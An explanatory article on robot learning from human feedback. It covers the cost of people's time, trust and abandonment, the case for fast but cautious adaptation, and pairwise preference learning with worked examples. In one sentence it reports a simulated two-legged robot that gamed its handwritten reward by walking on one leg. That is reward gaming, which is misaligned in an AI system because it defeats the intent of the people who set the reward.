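# Human feedback in robot learning: what it costs and why robots must adapt quickly to the people they serve

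## How people teach robots, and how the cost is counted

In robot learning from human feedback, people shape what a robot does by showing it, steering it, correcting it or judging it, so that an engineer doesn't have to code the behaviour. Researchers apply these methods to robot arms, robots that drive or walk, and exoskeletons, which are powered frames that a person wears. The teacher has to know the task but not robotics. Teaching takes time, however, and much of the research in the field aims to help robots learn more from less of the teacher's time.

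### From programming to teaching

A home robot with one arm might have the job of carrying cups from the living-room table to the dishwasher, past a vase on a low shelf. At every moment, its computer receives camera images and the positions of the joints, and a rule called the policy turns them into a movement. In current robots, the policy is usually a trained neural network, and it may also take an instruction. For example, a vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a sentence such as "clear the table" into robot movements.

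An engineer could try to write the robot's policy by hand. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as very manual and sometimes intractable, since the engineer has to specify the right action for every situation that might come up. Even small changes, such as a moved chair or a glass where there used to be a mug, create new situations.

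The engineer can instead use reinforcement learning, which means writing a score, called a reward, and letting the robot try things until it finds movements that score well. For the cup robot, the reward might be one point for each cup in the dishwasher, minus a little for each minute. It is hard to write a reward that covers everything a household minds, because the list is long and differs from house to house. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a similar robot whose reward covers only the distance to its goal. It may break a vase on the way because the reward doesn't penalize breaking things.

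Learning from people replaces one of these two handwritten pieces. In behaviour cloning, people supply examples that each pair a situation *x* with the action *u* the person took in it, and training adjusts the policy π until π(*x*) comes close to *u* across the examples. The alternative is to learn a reward model, a function *R*(*x*, *u*) that scores robot behaviour by how well it seems to match what a person wants. A second round of training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total, *R*(*x*₀, *u*₀) + γ*R*(*x*₁, *u*₁) + γ²*R*(*x*₂, *u*₂) and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cloning is simpler, but a reward model can also score movements nobody has shown the robot.

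### What the person does and what the robot gets

In a demonstration, a person takes the robot's arm through the whole task, such as moving a dish from the table to the dishwasher, by using a joystick or virtual-reality controller or by guiding the arm by hand. The robot records its sensor readings and the arm's movements. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that fitting a large pretrained model to a new task usually requires hundreds of high-quality demonstrations. His group has also tried a looser kind of demonstration, in which a person does the task with their own hands in front of a camera and software searches the robot's old recordings for similar motions. These demonstrations took about a fifth of the time to collect, but the method depends on the old recordings containing similar motions.

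Even a large set of demonstrations doesn't cover every situation a robot will meet. If a trained robot grips a cup slightly off-centre, its camera image differs a little from anything in the examples, so its next movement is a little worse, and the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. One remedy is intervention, in which a person takes over while the robot is working, steers it out of trouble and hands control back. This provides new examples from the situations that the robot's own mistakes produce, but they aren't always good examples. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced at steering robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. By a reference measure of how good each action was, the person's action beat the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. The group was small and the arm was simulated, but the result is reason enough not to copy every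 takeover blindly.

A correction changes the robot's proposed or current motion without doing the whole task for it. For example, someone might nudge the arm away from a vase as it passes a shelf. Several methods reviewed in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treat such a push as evidence of an unstated preference and adjust the reward model to give distance from the vase more weight in that house. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, also classes takeovers as corrections. It helps to count the cost of the two separately, because a nudge takes about a second, while a takeover needs a controller and someone who can operate it. Both require the person to notice the error, which is itself a skill.

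The remaining kinds of feedback ask the person only to judge behaviour, without steering the robot. In a preference comparison, the person watches two robot behaviours and says which is better, and a probability formula uses the answer to adjust the reward model slightly. In a rating, the person scores a single behaviour, say as bad, good or very good. Almost anyone can do either. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and Bıyık warns that a robot may need more rounds of such feedback than demonstrations. Ratings can also be inconsistent, because the same person may score the same movement differently when tired or distracted.

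People can give several of these kinds of feedback in words. "Keep further from the vase" is a correction, and "that was better" is a rating. Bıyık reports that one method for learning from spoken-style comments took a little over half the time of pairwise comparisons, because the person had to watch one behaviour instead of two. The person also chooses what to comment on, and the robot can learn something from that choice about what matters to them. However, the software has to connect the words to movements, and it can get this wrong.

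Either the robot or the person can start any of these. The robot can make a query, such as stopping by the shelf to ask whether its route is all right, or the person can give feedback unprompted. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a virtual-reality experiment on how robots should move around people. Feedback that participants gave when they chose to matched their sense of safety better than feedback the system asked for. This is a reason to let people speak up when they want to, but they have to be paying attention to the robot to notice a problem.

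### Five measures of cost

Feedback cost is what giving feedback takes from a person or their employer. There are at least five ways to measure it: number of inputs, minutes of attention, mental or physical effort, interruptions, and money. One of these can fall while another rises.

Researchers like to count people's inputs because a computer can log them. Of the 20 studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight counted the data points people supplied, while five measured how mentally demanding the work was, usually with a standard questionnaire in which participants rate a task's demands. A count is fine for comparing two ways of asking the same question, but it misses the time people spend watching. A person may have to watch a robot for an hour in order to press a button twice. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn while they work, person and robot together completed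 98 per cent of 1,009 episodes, and the operator took over only when the policy failed. Counting only the takeovers would understate the operator's work, because the operator supervised every episode.

The time people spend giving feedback is a better measure of its cost, and it is easy to record when they annotate recorded video. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 recordings of robot behaviour. Scoring the robot's progress directly in numbers took them 2.6 minutes for each minute of video. When they instead marked where each step of the task began and where the robot did badly, the time fell by more than 40 per cent, to 1.5 minutes, and the share of annotations that met the study's standard rose from 76 to 90 per cent.

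*I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move about and handle objects, distinguishes three measures of live takeovers: their number, the share of recorded time under human control, and their duration. Ten three-second takeovers and one thirty-second takeover both add up to half a minute of human control, but most people would much rather do the single longer one. Takeovers can also be more burdensome than they appear. In *Q-OIL*, they placed a greater burden on all eight participants than demonstrations did, relative to the length of the best possible path through the task.

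Interruptions have a cost because a person who helps a robot was usually doing something else. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, a method that makes a robot ask for fewer but longer takeovers, write the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *L* × *C* + *D*

where *C* is the number of switches of control between robot and person, *L* is the time that one switch takes, and *D* is the time the person spends steering. Each takeover involves two switches, one in and one out. If someone takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20*L* + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is 4*L* + 20. Suppose that walking over to the robot takes as long as 30 robot actions. Then the first pattern costs 620 units and the second 140, for the same 20 actions of help. (The 30 is an invented number: Hoque and colleagues leave *L* as a symbol and did not time anyone.)

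Employers measure cost in money, and that cost includes more than wages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, proposes that the cost per successful task should include failed attempts and a share of the initial cost of learning. It also points out that leaving out human effort overstates how autonomous a robot is.

### A sum for human time

A version of the sum that includes watching will do for most purposes:

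**human time = watching time + number of queries × (time to look and answer + time to get back to one's own work)**

In an example with invented numbers, the cup robot sends its owner 40 queries a day. Each takes 10 seconds to look at and answer, and the owner needs another 20 seconds to refocus on what they were doing. Nobody watches the robot between queries, so the total is 40 × 30 seconds, or 20 minutes of the owner's time a day.

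The owner spends 6 minutes and 40 seconds of those 20 minutes answering and the rest getting back to work. Halving the answering time with a better screen would therefore save 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while halving the number of queries would save 10 minutes. Batching the questions helps even more when the robot can wait for answers. With four batches of ten, the owner still spends 6 minutes and 40 seconds answering but has to resume work only four times, so the total falls to 8 minutes. Some questions can't wait for the next batch, such as when the robot has stopped with a full cup in its gripper.

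A person who watches the robot for an hour and presses a button twice gives far fewer inputs than one who gives 40, but spends three times as long.

The sum leaves out effort, which user studies have to measure separately. It also counts every query as worth asking, which isn't always true. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a low-cost robot arm practised on its own and, under one common rule, called for help after a run of failures. A retry straight after a failure succeeded as often as any other attempt, so the calls saved no robot time, and someone still had to answer them.

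### Who pays

Anyone who watches, answers or corrects a robot is its supervisor, but supervisors differ greatly in what feedback they can give. A feedback budget is the amount of feedback that a person or company can and will give over a stated period, and it depends on which of three parties gives it.

The user lives or works with the robot and gives unpaid feedback in between other things. Baraka and colleagues list low mental and physical load among the properties a teachable robot should have, arguing that people will otherwise be unwilling to teach it. The natural way to measure the user's burden is in minutes a day, and being interrupted probably bothers the user more than answering does.

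The technician sets the robot up and then mostly leaves. According to *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025), the historical weak point of learning from demonstrations is that it needs an operator who knows the task well, often over many training sessions. If a task takes 300 demonstrations at a minute each, plus half a minute each time to put the cups back (invented numbers again), the technician is there for seven and a half hours. That may be acceptable once, but it is hard to imagine paying for it every time the family buys new crockery.

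The third payer is a company that employs remote staff. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes a few supervisors serving many robots over the internet. The robots call for help, and whatever one robot learns from a takeover is shared with the whole fleet. The paper measures success by return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance divided by the human effort used. Continuous watching sharply lowers that ratio, so the company wants robots that call only when they must. The wage bill depends largely on how many robots each employee can cover. *IIFL* (2023), which builds on the same arrangement, assumes that a person can help only one robot at a time and that some failures, such as a delivery robot tipped on its side, need a physical reset, which remote staff can't do.

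Saving money for one party can make work for another. If the company cuts its remote staff and has the robot ask the owner instead, the company's costs fall, but its accounts don't include the time the owner spends helping the robot.

### Why chatbot budgets do not carry over

Bıyık notes that learning from comparisons is the standard technique for aligning the large models behind chatbots. Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people it affects need and want. Robots differ from chatbots in two ways that make the technique harder to apply to them.

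A chatbot developer pays annotators to compare answers, trains one model on all of their choices, and gives every user the result. If the annotators made 50,000 comparisons and the model had ten million users, for example, that would be one comparison for every 200 users. But much of what the cup robot has to learn is specific to one home, such as the fact that a vase belonged to somebody's grandmother, and labels collected elsewhere can't teach it that.

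Feedback also takes robot time. A computer can write two answers to a question in seconds, and a bad answer leaves nothing to clean up. A robot has to perform every behaviour in real time. If each of those 50,000 comparisons showed two new ten-second clips, the robot would be moving for about 278 hours, not counting the time people spent putting objects back. Real practice is less efficient. In the first session of *Practice Is Not Free*, more than half of the arm's execution time went on failed attempts, and over all sessions about a quarter of robot time went on returning to the start position and finding the objects. Most of the extra human time under the call-for-help rule came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

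Pooling data and feedback can give a robot sensible general habits before it arrives in a home. Fleets share data, annotators can label stored video from many machines, and simulators produce clips without wearing out hardware. Pooling does much less to teach a robot one household's preferences, and the people who can supply those can give the least feedback.

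## Why a robot in use has to adapt quickly

A home robot has to learn in little time as well as from little feedback, because its mistakes bother the person it is supposed to help. A laboratory robot can make mistakes for a month without bothering anyone but its engineers.

### Errors while it learns

A robot in use acts on what it has learned so far, so its user has to deal with every mistake it learns from. Suppose the cup robot passes too close to the vase three times a day and its owner corrects it each time. If it needs 50 corrections to change its path, the owner will be correcting it for about 17 days, compared with less than two days if it needs only five.

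This assumes that the owner sees every error and that each correction takes effect at once. An owner who sees only half of the errors needs 33 days to give 50 corrections, and the robot makes 100 errors in that time. Waiting for updates also prolongs a habit. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes the usual routine, in which the robot runs its old policy, collects feedback and pauses to train on it before starting a new run. If the cup robot trained once a week, even a habit that needs five corrections could last a week, or 21 errors.

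Myers and colleagues' alternative is to do most of the learning beforehand. They trained a simulated car on a range of driving preferences, so that on the road it only had to work out which of them its driver had. The car keeps a probability for each preference ω and updates it after every answer from the driver:

new probability of ω ∝ old probability of ω × chance that a driver with preference ω would give that answer

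For example, a car stuck behind a slower one might ask its driver whether to brake or overtake. In this example, a bold driver would answer "overtake" 90 per cent of the time and a cautious one 20 per cent (invented numbers). If the car initially treats the two types as equally likely, one answer of "overtake" makes it 82 per cent sure that its driver is bold. The car asks only when it expects the answer to improve its driving by more than a set threshold.

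Twenty-two people tried this online. The car asked about eight questions on average, and its speed ended up within 8 per cent of what people wanted, against 15 per cent for a method that asked whenever the car was uncertain. People rated how well the car had adapted at 5.3 out of 7, against 5.1 for the other method, which is not a significant difference. Myers and colleagues' method also assumes that the driver answers immediately, which they concede is a problem in city traffic. It is unlikely to work well for a driver whose preferences are unlike any in the training set.

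### Trust after errors

According to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), even one mistake can make a user lose trust in a robot. Experimental results are more mixed. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson deliberately had robots make errors while helping 19 people. Ten younger adults (median age 26) had one robot wipe shaving cream off a leg and another feed them with a spoon. Nine older adults (median age 83) tried only the feeding robot. Each task had nine rounds. The first three went well, and the other six included three errors, such as tipping food onto the person. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every third round.

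The younger adults' trust in the feeding robot fell when the errors began and stayed down. Their trust in the bathing robot also fell, but it had almost recovered by the last questionnaire, even though the errors had continued. The older adults' ratings didn't change significantly, perhaps because only four of the nine reported noticing an error. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the age groups, so the study doesn't establish that older people are more forgiving. Wald and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people with motor impairments said they would accept errors from a feeding robot up to 30 per cent of the time, which would be nine failures in a meal of 30 spoonfuls.

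Apologizing doesn't fully make up for a robot's error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust after a robot succeeded, after it failed and after it apologized. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Their willingness to rely on it again dropped after as few as two errors, which the cup robot, at three errors a day, would make on its first day. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) also found that trust fell after a deliberate violation and rose after an attempt at repair, but the analysis covered only 14 people. The errors in all three experiments were staged, so the results don't show how much trust a robot regains by visibly improving.

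### Giving up

People may trust a robot less and still use it. In Wald and colleagues' study, 16 of the 19 participants said afterwards that they would consider buying the feeding robot. Evidence about who stops using a device comes mostly from other assistive devices. Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with disabilities and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3 per cent of their devices, most often in the first year and after five years. People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs had changed. A device that adapts might help with poor performance and changed needs.

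The survey is more than thirty years old, and *From abandonment to adoption*, a review from 2026, calls the basic research on abandonment limited and outdated. But studies of artificial arms give similar figures. *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm* cites a review of 25 years of research in which, on average, adults abandoned 26 per cent of body-powered arms and 23 per cent of myoelectric ones, which have motors that respond to electrical signals from the muscles. Better learning wouldn't have prevented every case. In *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation*, half of the people with one amputation who had given up a myoelectric arm said it was broken or unreliable.

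Home robots can lose their users within days. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave a talking companion doll to 41 people. Six returned it within a week, and 11 of the other 35 did so after four months. A robot that took 17 days to unlearn a bad habit would still have had it when those first six people returned the doll. The people who kept the doll and those who returned it at four months rated its ease of use similarly, at 4.7 and 4.3 out of 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

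De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, and useful later (*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, 2017). They also found that users' opinions of 70 home robots dropped at first and later rose (*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, 2016). Some users evidently keep using a robot after a disappointing start, although the later averages may have risen partly because the least satisfied people had stopped using theirs.

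Even willing users may give less time than designers ask for. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people tried a robot that provides mental exercises for people with dementia. The researchers asked for one session a day for a week and got 31 sessions, about half as many as they expected. Two people lost interest and stopped. Another wanted to take part but put her visiting grandchildren first. A learning method that relies on daily feedback would take about twice as long with these users.

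None of these studies compared a robot that learns quickly with one that learns slowly. They make it plausible that learning quickly helps keep people using a robot, particularly in the first weeks, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

### How the robot's behaviour changes the feedback

Most methods for learning from corrections assume that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). Each of 60 participants watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it whenever they thought it needed correcting. The arm's planned movements would succeed 75 per cent of the time for half of the participants and 25 per cent of the time for the other half. The arm moved in one of three ways: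 efficiently towards its goal ("predictable"), along an exaggerated path that revealed the goal early ("legible"), or towards other holes first ("illegible"). Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

People corrected the better arm earlier than the worse one. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better arm. With legible movements, people stepped in when 16 per cent of the better arm's path remained, against 4 per cent for the worse arm. With predictable movements, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The result is less certain than its p-values imply, because the analysis treats every correction as independent even though each person made many.

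The paper also reports that people made more unnecessary corrections to the better arm, pushing it in 10 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, against 2 per cent for the worse arm. It reports that people missed more of the worse arm's failures, 11 per cent against 3, but this doesn't fit its other numbers. The worse arm had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes, so if people had missed 11 per cent of the failures, roughly a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures. The paper puts that share at 4 per cent. The figures do fit if the two measures were swapped, in which case people missed more of the better arm's failures, 7 per cent against 4. It would be unwise to rely on this result until someone has checked it.

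The change in when people push is enough to cause trouble for a learning robot. In the robot's first week, a push probably comes late and means that something is clearly going wrong. Once the robot performs well, people push at the first sign of a deviation. A robot that gives every push the same weight will therefore overreact as it improves, so it should probably adapt quickly at first and more cautiously later.

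Feedback also depends on whether people can see the robot learn. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, argue that teachers expect a pupil to change during the lesson, while many robots update only afterwards. They reviewed 20 studies in which a person taught a robot, drawn from the 195 references in Baraka and colleagues' survey, and recruited no participants of their own. They sorted the studies by how often the robot updated (never, once after the teaching, at intervals during it, or continuously) and how often it would have seemed to the teacher to update.

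The two often differed, because teachers judge learning by what the robot does. In studies with scripted robots that couldn't learn, people still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for the robot. In another study, collecting all the demonstrations before training took longer and was more mentally demanding than teaching a robot that updated along the way, and it produced redundant examples. The cup robot's owner faces the same problem if the robot updates only overnight. After the first correction that day, the owner can't tell whether the second and third are needed. These conclusions each rest on a few studies, and Dallas and colleagues don't claim to have reviewed the field systematically.

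### Needs that differ and change

Training before delivery can't determine what each user wants, as with the grandmother's vase. Myers and colleagues let participants choose a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second. A car set to 25 at the factory would be 25% too fast for a driver who preferred 20.

Needs also change after delivery. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (2026) reports interviews with ten stroke survivors. Nine had used standing frames or supports in hospital, and none continued after going home. One recorded reason was that they had recovered enough not to need them, but others were cost, bulk and losing access to hospital equipment.

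A user's changing needs are a reason for a robot to keep learning, but they are a reason to learn quickly only if they change often. If they change every two months, a robot that takes 17 days to catch up is out of date more than a quarter of the time, while one that takes two days is out of date about 3 per cent of the time. If they change every five years, either robot learns fast enough.

### The case against haste

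A robot that changes its behaviour after one correction will often change it wrongly. If each correction has an 80 per cent chance of reflecting what the owner wants (an invented figure), a robot that acts on the first will be wrong one time in five. If it waits for three and follows the majority, it will be wrong about one time in ten, and with five, about one time in 17. If the robot makes three errors a day and the owner corrects each one, waiting for three corrections takes about a day and halves the risk of a wrong change, which seems worthwhile for most habits. The robot can also misinterpret a sound correction, for instance by taking a push away from a vase as a request to slow down.

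Frequent change also makes a robot hard to predict, and predictability is part of trust. Wald and colleagues' questionnaire asked people whether they knew what the robot would do next time. People adapt to their devices too, so a robot that keeps changing may undo what its owner has learned about it. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, one reason people gave for abandoning a technology was that updates had made it harder to use. Even a small change confused one user in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, whose replacement robot looked identical but restarted its count of the days since it was first switched on.

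Some behaviour should stay fixed whatever one user wants. An owner in a hurry might push the cup robot along whenever it slows down near a toddler. Ten such pushes would be consistent evidence of the owner's preference, but the robot's speed also affects the toddler, who has had no say in it. The manufacturer can let the owner change the route past the shelf and still lock the speed limit near people.

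### Stopping doesn't wait for learning

Five corrections may be acceptable for teaching a robot a better route past the vase, but not for getting its arm to stop pressing down on someone's leg. Pressing on the leg was one of the deliberate errors in Wald and colleagues' bathing task, and the experimenters halted the arm with a stop control that involved no learning. Wang and colleagues also kept an experimenter behind a curtain within reach of an emergency stop.

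A stop control has to work the first time, for anyone who uses it, even if the robot's policy gives a high score to carrying on. Fixed limits on force and speed add protection when nobody notices the danger in time. For less serious repeated errors, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends automatically switching to asking for confirmation or to a safer fallback. A simple error count could trigger the switch. The robot can learn from a stop afterwards, as from any other correction, but nothing it learns should be able to disable the stop or raise the limits.

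## Teaching a robot arm by comparing pairs of clips

Choosing the better of two short clips takes no skill with robots, but a robot learns very little from each choice. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, wrote that a leading method of the time needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer. At an assumed five seconds each, that is about 35 hours of continuous answering. They reported cutting the number of comparisons 20-fold by first training the reward model on other tasks. Their paper is four years old, and researchers have since found other ways to reduce the number of comparisons, but it is still a good place to start because Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with people and described what went wrong.

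### From a choice to a reward

The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the clip's total is the sum of those scores. To connect totals to choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(*S*_A) / (exp(*S*_A) + exp(*S*_B))

where *S*_A and *S*_B are the two totals. Suppose the cup robot's reward model gives a total of 3 to clip A, in which the arm passes close to the vase, and 2 to clip B, in which it takes a wider route. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the owner prefers A. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 would give the same answer.

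Suppose the owner picks B, to which the reward model had assigned a 27 per cent chance. Training then adjusts the model to make that choice more likely, by raising B's total, lowering A's, or both. The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the owner's choice. Here the penalty is 1.3, and it would have been 0.3 if the owner had picked A, so a surprising answer generally changes the model more. But one answer doesn't show why the owner preferred B. The reason could be the distance from the vase, the arm's speed or the height of the cup, and it takes more comparisons to tell which.

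### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The arm acts under its current policy while a computer stores what it does.
2. After a set number of actions, the computer cuts pairs of short clips from the store, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The computer adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it scores better under the new reward model, and the arm carries on.

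A person teaching Hejna and Sadigh's simulated arm to close a door, for example, answered ten questions for every 10,000 actions the arm took, for a total of 100 questions. The questions have to be spread out because people can only judge what the arm has already done. They can't compare two ways of carrying a block until the arm can pick it up.

The figure of 25,000 is for *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method itself designed to reduce the number of answers needed. Before anyone answers a question, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, the computer rescores all the stored movements so that the policy can keep learning from them.

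PEBBLE doesn't always need thousands of comparisons. The researchers trained some simulated robots by comparing one-second clips themselves, which took at most an hour of human time. Fifty comparisons were enough to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on a handwritten reward had earned a top score while walking on only one leg, and 200 comparisons taught it to use both. Arms that handle objects needed far more comparisons, which a script made using the true rewards.

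### Learning from ten earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh proposed that a reward model shouldn't have to learn each task from scratch, because tasks resemble each other. Comparisons of clips from window and drawer tasks cover much of what matters for doors, such as getting the gripper to the handle.

The reward model was pretrained on ten simulated tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, or 1.5 million pairs in all. A computer labelled the pairs by choosing the clip that scored higher on the task's existing handwritten reward. At five seconds per pair, a person would have needed about 2,080 hours to label them all, or a year of full-time work.

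Ordinary pretraining would look for one set of weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that fits all the tasks reasonably well. Hejna and Sadigh instead used a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which looks for weights that a little further training can turn into a good reward model for any one of the tasks. If ψ stands for the starting weights and *L*ᵢ(ψ) for the average penalty on task *i*'s comparisons, MAML minimizes

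Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(ψ − α∇*L*ᵢ(ψ))

The expression in the outer brackets is what the weights become after one small training step on task *i*. ∇*L*ᵢ is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. MAML therefore evaluates the starting weights by how well they perform after the step. Weights that fit every task badly can still be a good start if one step on a task makes them fit it well.

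On a new task, the computer restarts from the pretrained weights each time a batch of answers arrives and adapts them using all the answers so far. A version that kept training from the latest weights did worse.

With a script answering, the method succeeded nearly every time on almost all of six new simulated tasks, using between 200 and 2,500 answers per task. On five of them it did as well as a policy trained directly on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of answers. The drawer took 1,000. (That is a twentieth of 20,000, not of 25,000, so the two figures for PEBBLE don't quite agree.)

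PEBBLE had no earlier tasks to learn from, so the comparison is more a measure of how much 1.5 million labels that no person had to give can help than evidence of a better way to use a person's answers. The person still has fewer questions to answer, as long as earlier tasks are available and the new one resembles them. For a very different task, Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better.

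### Results with people and on a real arm

One expert, who knew the method and the simulated tasks, trained policies for four of them: moving a point to a target (36 answers per policy), reaching with a simple arm (48), closing a window (64) and closing a door (100). The expert could skip pairs that were too hard to judge, but skips counted towards the total. Hejna and Sadigh report that their method worked on the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE did better on the door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. Their reward model had learned in pretraining to give higher rewards for taking hold of the handle first, which was unnecessary here.

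On the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the pretrained method than with PEBBLE. (Hejna and Sadigh plot these results but don't give the numbers.) The pretrained method's clips were easier to tell apart. Near the end of the window task, one of its pairs showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's pair at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to distinguish.

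Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the reaching task. The pretrained method beat PEBBLE for all four users. It tolerated wrong answers as long as at least 75 per cent of a person's choices agreed with the true reward, and performed worse below that level.

No person's answers went into the test on a real arm. Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation with artificial labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then ran them on a Franka Panda, a common research arm. For two targets in each task, the average distance from the target was:

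| Task | Pretrained method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first target | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second target | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, first target | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second target | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The pretrained method ended closer to the target every time, but all four of its average distances were above the limits Hejna and Sadigh set for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

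### Are a hundred answers tolerable?

Hejna and Sadigh argue that nobody could reasonably give thousands of answers, but that around a hundred is "not too daunting". At five seconds each, 100 answers take about 8 minutes. That sounds bearable, but it is an assumption, because they judged how practical the questions were by the number of skips and didn't report asking anyone how tiring the work was. All four participants had a background in the field, so they probably had more patience with a learning robot than most owners would.

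Five seconds per question may be optimistic too. The expert trained four policies at once, two with each method, and answered about 400 door questions in an hour, or one every nine seconds. The window questions took nearly eleven seconds each. These times include some waiting while the computer trained, which Hejna and Sadigh couldn't separate from the time spent answering.

Training four policies at once also gave the expert more to do between batches. An owner teaching one task would get 100 questions in ten batches and have to wait or do something else in between. If the owner takes 20 seconds to get back to other work after each batch, as in the earlier example, the total time rises from 8 minutes to nearly 12.

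Training also takes up the robot's time. The expert's 100 answers about the door task were spread over about 100,000 simulated actions. If a real arm made ten actions a second (an invented rate), those would take nearly three hours, not counting the time to reopen the door after each attempt. The owner would probably have to judge clips of a simulated arm in a simulated living room, and somebody would have to build that simulation first. Some comparisons can't use clips, such as those between exoskeleton settings, because the wearer has to walk with each one.

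A hundred answers therefore seem reasonable for a task that the robot learns once and performs for years, but they are far too many for a single household preference, such as how much room to leave around a vase.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Most methods choose which pairs of clips to ask about so that the robot learns more from each answer. Hejna and Sadigh train three slightly different reward models and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Suppose the three models put the chance that the owner prefers the wide route past the vase at 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 33 percentage points. For a pair in which one clip shows the arm dropping a cup, the models might put the chance that the owner prefers the other clip at 97, 95 and 96 per cent. That standard deviation is less than one point, so the computer would ask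 about the vase.

PEBBLE's preferred rule picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. Its weakness is that it can pick pairs that are 50:50 because the two clips are equally good. If all three models predicted 50 per cent for such a pair, their disagreement would be zero and the first rule would skip it.

In their driving study, Myers and colleagues used a third approach, the expected value of information, to decide when the car should ask:

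**value of asking = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now**

The car stuck behind a slower one initially treats bold and cautious drivers as equally likely. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 to a bold driver and 0 to a cautious one, while braking is worth 2 and 8 (invented numbers). Without asking, either action is worth 5 on average. With the answer rates used earlier, there is a 55 per cent chance that the driver answers "overtake". The probability that the driver is bold then rises to 82 per cent, which makes overtaking worth 8.2. If the driver answers "brake", the probability that the driver is cautious rises to 89 per cent, and braking is worth 7.3. The average over the two answers is 7.8, compared with 5 without asking, so the question is worth 2.8. If both kinds of driver would want the same action, the question would be worth nothing, however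 uncertain the car was about its driver.

(The formula printed in the paper finds the best action for each type of driver separately before averaging, as if the car already knew the type. That version gives every question a value of exactly zero, so it is probably a slip in notation. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

When people tried the car, the rival method that asked whenever the car was uncertain needed an average of 10.3 questions, against 8.2 for this one. It also matched people's preferred speed less well than a method that asked at random moments, with an average error of 15 per cent against 11. One likely reason is that, on average, 8.5 of its questions were the same as the one just before. Asking when uncertain evidently helps little if the answer won't reduce the uncertainty. The study tested people only on driving, though, and a simulated expert gave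 the answers for the robot arm that pushed a cup to a target.

### When the chosen pairs look the same

Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to people. A reward model receives joint positions as numbers, so its predictions can depend on differences that nobody could see in a clip. So they let people skip pairs and chose the first half of the window and door questions at random.

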